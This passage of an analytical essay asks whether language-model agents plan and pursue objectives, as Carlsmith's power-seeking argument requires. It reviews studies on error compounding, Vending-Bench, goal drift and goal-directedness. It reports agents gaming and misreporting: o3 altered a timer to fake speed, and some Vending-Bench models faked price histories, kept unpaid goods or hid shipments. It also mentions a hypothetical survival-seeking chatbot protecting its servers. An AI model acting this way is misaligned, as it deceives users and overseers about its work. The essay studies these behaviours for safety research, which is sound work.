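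METR's tasks could provide more evidence without much new work. Nguyen and Fithian's method relates a task's difficulty to the time a human takes to finish it, but they note that it would work with any other label. Programmers could rate each of the 228 tasks for how far ahead a solver has to look, without seeing how any agent did. If agents failed more often at tasks with high ratings than at others of the same length, a lack of foresight would probably be limiting them. If that difference shrank from one generation of models to the next, the change would be much better evidence of improved planning than a longer horizon is.

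## Does an agent whose errors compound still count as a planner?

An agent can choose every step of a long task sensibly and still fail because it makes one mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of completing 500 steps is less than 1%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar reasoning in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If he was right, one could doubt that language-model agents execute plans at all, as Carlsmith's condition requires.

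The same arithmetic also makes small improvements very valuable. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with probability s if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H at which an agent has a 50% chance of success is 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On a test of single steps, that improvement would be less than one percentage point, even though the agent could handle tasks ten times as long.

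These figures depend on two assumptions that Sinha and colleagues adopt only for illustration. One is that every step carries the same, independent risk of error. An agent that makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half also averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its mistakes fall on fewer tasks.

The simple arithmetic also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step catches and repairs half of its errors, its effective rate is 99.5%, and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it does as well as an agent that makes a tenth as many. How many it can repair depends on the work, since an agent can undo a bad code edit but can't take back an email it has sent. Repairing failed steps is part of what distinguishes a planner,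 so arithmetic that assumes agents lack this ability can't show that they don't plan.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to METR's data, with time in place of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then falls by half over every further stretch of the same length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

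S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Given a half-life, the formula gives the horizon for any success rate. An agent with a 16-hour half-life succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 99% of the time on tasks of 14 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of less than a minute and a half.

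Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he judged this from METR's published graphs and made no formal statistical comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, his formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas Ord's formula predicts about three times shorter. Agents were therefore somewhat less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk implies.

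People departed from the formula much further. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant risk of failure they should have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, not every hour and a half.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might only reflect a mixture of more and less able people.

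Ord gave up the constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with a second number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the formula is the same as the old one. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved, while the estimate for people is 0.37. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last row uses METR's formula with the same slope as the earlier four-hour-horizon example.

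| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5 hours | 14 minutes | 25% |
| Falling risk (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 35% |
| METR's curve | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 33% |

The last two curves fit the data about equally well but give very different horizons at 99%, and Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The agent will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Its risk on each task is constant, but seems to fall over time because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier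 kind.

Repeated runs of the same task help get around this problem. If the risk stays constant throughout each task, two runs should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. This holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the risk falls as a task goes on, doubling the length less than doubles the total risk, so two runs should both succeed less often than a single run on tasks twice as long. They should both succeed more often if the risk rises.

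Zhao found no model for which pairs did clearly worse. Pairs did clearly better for all five leading models in METR's original set of tasks, including o3 and GPT-5, which suggests a rising risk. In METR's larger set from January 2026, the pattern was less consistent, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a short task is like the beginning of a long one, but nobody has checked this, and long tasks might be harder throughout. It is therefore unclear whether newer agents depart from Ord's constant risk, and in which direction.

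If independent slips caused most failures, an agent's results on repeated runs of the same task would vary more than Nguyen and Fithian found. An agent probably fails many long tasks because they contain something it can't do, which can happen even when it plans well.

### When someone else supplies the plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that needs no planning. The model gets a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total is 12 after the first word and −18 after the second. The list contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the sequence of words is the plan.

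Almost every model tested got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best open model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the fiftieth turn required no more knowledge or skill than the first.

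Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption that the risk of error is constant. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes already in it could have caused this. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of earlier turns. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was corrected, but their accuracy at that turn fell as more wrong answers were added. Larger models were just as vulnerable to this as smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at continuing any pattern in the text, including a pattern of mistakes.

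If a system makes more errors because it has just seen some, that is much stronger evidence against planning than an ordinary slip is. The system is continuing a document, as AutoGPT was when it invented user feedback, whereas a person who finds errors in a column of figures has a reason to be more careful.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. Outcome training may have made them less likely to simply continue the text and more likely to answer correctly. They also worked without their reasoning from previous turns, which could have reduced the influence of those turns. Deleting the history helped non-reasoning models too.

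Sinha and colleagues scored each step by whether the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they kept adding correctly to a wrong total without repairing it. An agent working on a real project would have to notice such an error.

Writing out reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

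These failures, like the Tower of Hanoi results, occurred when the models already knew what to do, so an agent's failure on a long task is weak evidence that its plan was bad. Sinha and colleagues also found models repeating their own errors in more realistic tests, including GAIA and WebShop, but keeping a running total is much simpler than most work. There is only one correct next step, and a wrong total never produces an error message.

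### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and sends a subagent to fill the machine. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the agent sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens and whatever it looks up in its notes.

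Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs that went wrong and seldom recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so limited memory was probably not the main cause.

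Sonnet's shortest run began to go wrong when it assumed an order had arrived before it had. It told the subagent to fill the machine, which failed because there was nothing to put in it. It also misread the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team and announced the business was closing. When it saw that it was still paying the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

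Some of this apparently mad behavior makes sense as planning from false beliefs. An owner who had closed a business and found that someone was still taking money from its account might well report it. As with Carlsmith's share-trading system, the fault was in the world model and not in the objective. Sonnet went wrong earlier, when it should have inferred from the failed restocking that the goods weren't there. The later failures all stemmed from that one uncorrected belief, rather than from many independent slips.

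Breakdowns like this seem to have become much rarer. A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year of business with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074 over five runs. That range would have been much wider if even one run had collapsed. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, so the agents now stay in business but are far from running it well.

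Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a year-long vending-machine test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected throughout that it was being tested, treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It was right about the test and had not lost track of its business, but consistently acting on its suspicion seems to have cost it money.

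Real customers are harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models set up their own businesses with real money. One business, which prints funeral programmes on the day they are ordered, has lost $503 on two sales. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 businesses in the first round had lost money. The best-ranked model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost the least. Most new businesses would probably lose money in their first three days, so these results are weak evidence about any kind of planning.

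### Accidents or wrong goals?

The worry about power-seeking AI is that a system will pursue the wrong goal competently for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that go wrong do so in a consistent direction at all. They divided error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

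Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, SWE-bench repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. For SWE-bench, they compared which tests the agent's code passed on each attempt. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had more inconsistent errors but were about as accurate.

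Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it reliably.

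Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it pursues a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers reward by mistake, which they expect a model to pursue consistently.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is only a ratio. A model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, though it could still be very good at achieving its goals. He also argues that the paper ignores systems that hide their aims, since these would behave well while being measured. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the comparison of longer and shorter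 attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the extra variance may come from the questions rather than the models.

In the comments below RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their summary of the work. They maintained that the finding about length was extremely robust. They also replied that a system's hidden aims would show up as bias, because the system would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if a test gives the system a reason to act on those aims, and a multiple-choice question about science probably doesn't.

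For the planning condition, the bigger limitation is that the measure compares separate attempts, while planning happens within a single attempt. An agent that chose a different bad plan each time and carried out every one perfectly would be a planner, yet its errors would look almost entirely incoherent. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study whether errors within a single attempt are consistent.

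Some models misbehaved consistently within long Vending-Bench runs. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use on suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This behaviour is closer to pursuing a badly specified goal, making as much money as possible, than to an accident. These are only a few examples from one simulated business, but they make it hard to believe that long tasks lead mainly to random failures.

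### How reliable must a planner be?

One can argue that an agent whose errors compound fails the condition, because the condition requires the agent to execute plans. Carlsmith's later work also requires enough coherence to see a plan through. Someone who announces a hundred plans and completes one is not executing plans in any useful sense, and an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete fewer than one in a hundred 500-step tasks.

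Carlsmith's planning condition sets no minimum success rate, and any reasonable minimum would exclude people too. The skilled professionals METR hired completed only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, but nobody concludes from this that they couldn't plan. It would also be odd if the same agent counted as a planner on 50-step tasks but not on 500-step tasks when it chose each step in the same way.

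Repeated attempts can also make up for some unreliability. A coding agent, for example, can keep guessing until its tests pass. An agent with a 37% chance of success on each of five independent attempts will succeed at least once 90% of the time. Repetition helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds, someone can recognise the successful attempt, and the failures have no serious consequences.

The case against a threshold is better, because how an agent fails matters more than how often. Under the predictive standard, an agent is a planner over the stretches of work where we can predict what it does by treating it as one. An isolated error at step 60 doesn't undermine the prediction for the first 59 steps, and if the agent then goes back and repairs the damage, it is behaving as a planner would. It isn't behaving that way if errors in its record cause it to make more errors, or if it keeps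 sending the same failed command. These failures are reasons to deny that the agent is executing a plan at that point, even if its overall success rate is high.

By this standard, the non-reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested were poor executors, and the best current agents are fairly good ones. We can't tell from success rates alone how good they are. Zhao suggests planting errors in an agent's work and running the same task at several lengths to see whether the agent notices a mistake, repairs it or gets worse because of it.

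Reliability matters much more to whether an agent is dangerous than to whether it counts as a planner. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of carrying out some harmful plan. If their failures are independent and go unnoticed, at least one copy will almost certainly succeed. If the copies try one after another and people shut them all down after the first failure, the chance of success is 1%. The agents plan equally well in both cases, so the difference in danger comes entirely from whether people notice a failure and respond. Unreliable agents can also do serious damage by accident, but Carlsmith's argument is not about accidental harm.

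Compounding errors may therefore give people some protection from an agent with a harmful plan, but that protection could disappear quickly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise the chance of completing a 500-step plan from less than 1% to 61%, even if the agent got no better at making plans.

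## Do agents pursue objectives, or only produce text that describes pursuing them?

Part of Carlsmith's condition is that an agent has an objective, which it could lack even if it carried out every plan perfectly. Language models learn from text by people who want things, so they can write as though they wanted things too. A coding agent could therefore write that it is determined to find a bug without having that objective, just as a novelist can write that a detective is determined to solve a case without caring about the case.

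### Simulators and actors

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes the best-known case for doubting that language models pursue objectives. It compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a woman walking to a shop. The woman has a goal, but the laws aren't directed at it. Similarly, a model that predicts text can continue a weather report or a story about a smuggler who has a careful plan. The essay calls the model a simulator and the things it writes about simulacra. A simulated smuggler can plan and adapt, but the model would continue a story about a customs officer just as readily, and it may write an ending in which the smuggler is caught if that is more likely.

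janus argues that GPT does not have the goal of predicting text well, because a system with that goal should try to make text easier to predict, or to stop people switching it off, and nothing in GPT's training would encourage either. During this kind of training, a model assigns probabilities to text that somebody else wrote. It never acts on its own output, so the training can't favour output that has useful consequences.

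*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing a part. Hidden instructions at the start of a conversation describe a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model writes what that character would probably say. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance and the part can change during the conversation.

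Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. The model replies that it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions until the model reveals it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. An agent's objective might be just as unsettled, and one could check by stopping an agent halfway through a job and resuming it many times from the same record. However, Shanahan and colleagues point out that the model could easily commit to an object by writing it down where the user can't see it. Most agents already have something like this, since the user's request stays in the context and the agent often keeps a task list.

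Carlsmith's plan generator is a simpler case, because it writes plans without using them to choose what it does. The table shows the expected behavior of each kind of system when circumstances change. These predictions seem to follow from the two essays, though neither essay sets them out in this form.

| What the system is doing | Something blocks its route | Its record shows it pursuing a different goal |
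|---|---|---|
| Simulating characters | It writes whatever is likely to come next, which could be success, failure or a new scene | It continues with the different goal |
| Playing a part | It does what its character would do | Its part may change |
| Generating plans | It may write a new plan, but its actions need not follow it | Its plans may change, but its actions need not |
| Pursuing an objective | It looks for another route to the same result | It returns to its own goal |

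An agent that gets around obstacles may still be role-playing, since a model playing a determined engineer would also look for another route. Changing the record is a better test.

### What outcome training changes

Both essays are mainly about models that have only learned to predict text. The premise that a model's words have no consequences during training is false for outcome training, which rewards the attempts that succeed. *Simulators* accepts that in reinforcement learning, the trained network and the agent tend to be the same thing. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their account applies after reinforcement learning, though they expect it to remain useful.

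In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. A model that has only imitated programmers runs the tests because programmers do. After outcome training, it also runs them because doing so has led to success, so its behaviour now depends on its results. Butlin attributes a more demanding kind of agency only to systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures, and he thinks one could reasonably call this acting for reasons.

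Carlsmith's condition is closer to the demanding kind. A habit built up by reward could satisfy the minimal kind without any prediction of outcomes, and the simulated hide-and-seek players may have had only such habits. Butlin's account gives good reason to think that outcome training can direct a system at something, but it doesn't show that the system plans. Outcome training might also leave the simulator in place and only make one of its characters, one who finishes tasks, far more likely. Knowing how developers trained a model isn't enough to rule this out.

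### Does it matter whether the agent is only playing?

Under Carlsmith's predictive standard, the sceptics' distinction between pursuing a goal and playing a character that pursues it makes no difference, provided that treating the agent as pursuing the goal predicts how it adapts to obstacles. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside any gap between planning with a model of the world and behaving just as if one did, because he assumes it affects no prediction. Shanahan and colleagues come close to agreeing. They write that once a chatbot can send email or move money, the distinction between acting for itself and playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot", since a user it swindles loses the money either way.

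The risk argument is about what systems will do, so whether an agent has an objective matters to it only if the answer affects behaviour. A sceptic could object that this replaces the question of whether the agent has an objective with the question of what it will do. That objection would be right if we wanted to know whether an agent can feel disappointment, for instance, because predicting its behaviour wouldn't be enough to tell us.

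A more serious weakness of the reply is that playing a character who has a goal can lead to different behaviour from pursuing that goal. An actor playing a man dying of thirst will walk round a fallen chair to reach a jug of water. We can predict everything he does during the play by assuming that he is thirsty, but we need to know that he is acting to predict that he will walk past the jug once the curtain falls.

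For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the curtain is a change in the text. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing an AI that wants to survive. The chatbot might try to protect the servers it runs on, the program that serves all its users, or only the current conversation, depending on what the conversation has implied. Someone who thought it had a fixed wish to survive would often be wrong about which of these it would protect.

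So the reply works only if the goal keeps predicting what the agent does when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter to someone with that goal. Researchers can test this. They also need a way to rule out goals invented after the fact, because one can be made to fit any behaviour. AutoGPT's loops, for example, would fit the goal of issuing the same command forever.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

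MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea about beliefs and desires into a number. They pick a possible goal and work out how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, from choosing at random to choosing perfectly, while assuming as little else about the system as possible. They then take the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision, the score is the average of

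ln(q) − ln(1/n)

where n is the number of available actions and q is the probability that the best-fitting model gave to the action the system took.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeker also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average of ln(q) is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(½), or about −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the result was an accident.

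A system can't score above zero for a goal that its actions don't affect. But if the goal can be about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because we can define its goal as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from measuring a language model against the text it writes. An agent with tools is a better subject, because we can measure how well its actions fit an effect outside the text, such as a working program.

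The measure has only been tested on small grid worlds, and computing it for anything complicated may be impractical. It also covers only situations in which the system has been observed, so a system that pursues a goal and one that merely imitates pursuing it would get the same score if they behaved differently only when unobserved.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's results with what its abilities should allow:

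Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, but the model has to measure it, and each measurement is off by about 10%. It can measure as often as it likes, and averaging 16 measurements would cut the typical error to a quarter of that. The researchers tested how well the model can measure in a separate task, where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that measured equally well and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimates. If random towers averaged 15 cm, this builder's averaged 18 cm and the model's averaged 17 cm, the model would score 2/3.

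None of the eight models tested was fully goal-directed on this task. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. On a harder task that also involved measuring, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but went ahead without following that plan.

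The models did better when the researchers gave them the heights and asked them to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. This was in some ways a tougher test of whether they would keep pursuing the goal, since the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made many mistakes but scored very high for goal-directedness, because they built about as well as when building was their only task.

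The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model and not just an effect of how a particular task is worded. Encouragement helped only a little. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers got taller but were still much shorter than it could have built.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models served the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stopped measuring early could have been serving that other goal well. The researchers also tried reasoning models but excluded them because the models often made up the environment's responses. AutoGPT did the same when it invented user feedback. This is what we would expect if the simulator view is right, since the environment's reply is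 just the next part of the text.

### Was the agent wrong about its goal or its position?

An agent can also head in the wrong direction because it is mistaken about where it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a grid with walls, up to 15 squares on a side, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for particular directions.

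The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was only roughly accurate, with about 70% of its squares correct. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. Many of its mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves towards a goal whose location it represented slightly wrong.

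Some of those matches must be coincidence, because there are only four directions and often two are equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better on average than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They don't claim to have shown that the map causes the moves.

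Their experiments with keys give some support to the simulator view. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in games, so a model trained on a lot of text about games may go for one regardless of its instructions. Even so, it reached the goal in 99% of those runs. The assigned goal explained most of its behaviour, and an association from its training text explained many of the exceptions.

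### Changing the record

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal over a long run. The agent manages a simulated investment fund and has to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. No set of shares does both. The agent then receives messages that press it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch, such as an email saying that pensioners depend on the fund's profits. The researchers measure goal drift as the drop in the proportion of the budget spent on shares that serve the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If that proportion falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

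When the instructions stated only the goal of maximising profit, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Also telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions removed nearly all the drift.

This drift is weaker evidence that the agents lack an objective than it seems. A fund manager whose staff and investors say they care about the climate might reasonably take that into account. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages caused more drift when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, which developers train models to have. The agents may have been giving up the goal in the prompt for one they had learned in training.

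In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which had more than 90,000 tokens before the switch. After the switch, agents in general were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

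To find the cause, the researchers then replaced the early phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. Agents drifted much less, so length alone didn't explain the drift. When the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, agents did worse the more such replies they saw. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, as a simulator would. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

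*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the strongly worded instructions, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 steps and had a newer model take over, with GPT-4o mini's actions in the newer model's record as though they were its own.

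Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and usually went further. Reasoning models resisted this better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning often identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited record was longer and included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Several other models put new money into the right shares but kept their old holdings.

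These results fit the simulator view well for some models and badly for others. If an agent drops its goal because the record shows it doing something else, the goal predicted its behaviour only while the text matched the goal. GPT-5.1 behaved as one would expect of a system with an objective. Outcome training may partly explain this, since reasoning models generally did better, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

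Sticking to a goal can also be misleading evidence that an agent has a firm objective. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its original instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, but they may just have been continuing the pattern of the earlier steps. With reasoning switched on, Claude usually adopted the new goal.

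These results all come from a simple simulation with two opposed goals. In a second setting, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room, an inherited record had quite a different effect, so the results from the fund may not carry over to other work. None of these studies tested this on a current coding agent halfway through a long job, which would be more realistic.

### Persistence and cheating

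Newer agents seem more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept working towards its objective where earlier models had stopped. A model playing a determined character would also persist, so persistence doesn't settle whether the agent is playing a part. But it is evidence against the agent being only a plan generator, because a plan generator's actions wouldn't reliably keep serving the plan it had written.

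Cheating on tests is better evidence that agents choose actions for their results. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a larger set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the timer so that the program seemed fast. When METR asked whether this was what the user had wanted, o3 answered no. Newer models still do this sort of thing. GPT-5.5, for example, passed off a generated picture as a view of its 3D model.

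An agent that had only learned to imitate good programmers would have little reason to alter the timer, because good programmers rarely do. Altering it makes sense as a way to get a better score. o3 also cheated far more often on the research tasks, where it could generally see how the scoring worked. We would expect that difference if o3 were choosing actions for their effect on the score, although the research tasks were also harder.

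Cheating could still be a habit. If an agent sometimes earned reward during training by tampering with a timer, training would have made tampering more likely whether or not the agent foresaw the effect. An experimenter could test for this by scoring the agent in a way it has never encountered, with a weakness unlike any in its training, and seeing whether it finds a way to exploit that weakness. An agent that had only learned particular tricks should fail to find one.

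Even if the agent does choose actions for their results, cheating doesn't reveal its final goal. o3 altered the timer to get a good score instead of making the program faster, so speed can't have been its main objective in that run. But its objective might have been the score itself, finishing the task, or making the user believe it had succeeded, since any of these would have led it to alter the timer.

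A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues explains why it is hard to identify an agent's final goal from its behaviour. If an agent can affect its final goal only through some intermediate result, its behaviour will look at least as strongly directed at that result as at the goal. For example, an agent whose final goal is approval, and which can get it only through a high score, will look just like one whose final goal is a high score.

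They found a related problem in one of their grid worlds. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, an agent that moved perfectly always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those squares better than it fitted its actual goal. An agent that always takes the easiest way to satisfy its user could mislead an observer in the same way.

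An experimenter could separate the possible goals by telling the agent that nobody will see the score, letting it end the task without a score, or having the user reward an honest report of failure. An agent pursuing approval should stop altering the timer once honesty brings more approval, while one pursuing the score should continue.

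## If agents meet the condition, how much of the power-seeking argument follows?

The agentic planning condition is necessary to Carlsmith's argument but far from sufficient. AlphaGo meets it and poses no threat, because its world model contains only a Go board. Showing that language-model agents meet the condition would therefore leave much of the argument unproven.

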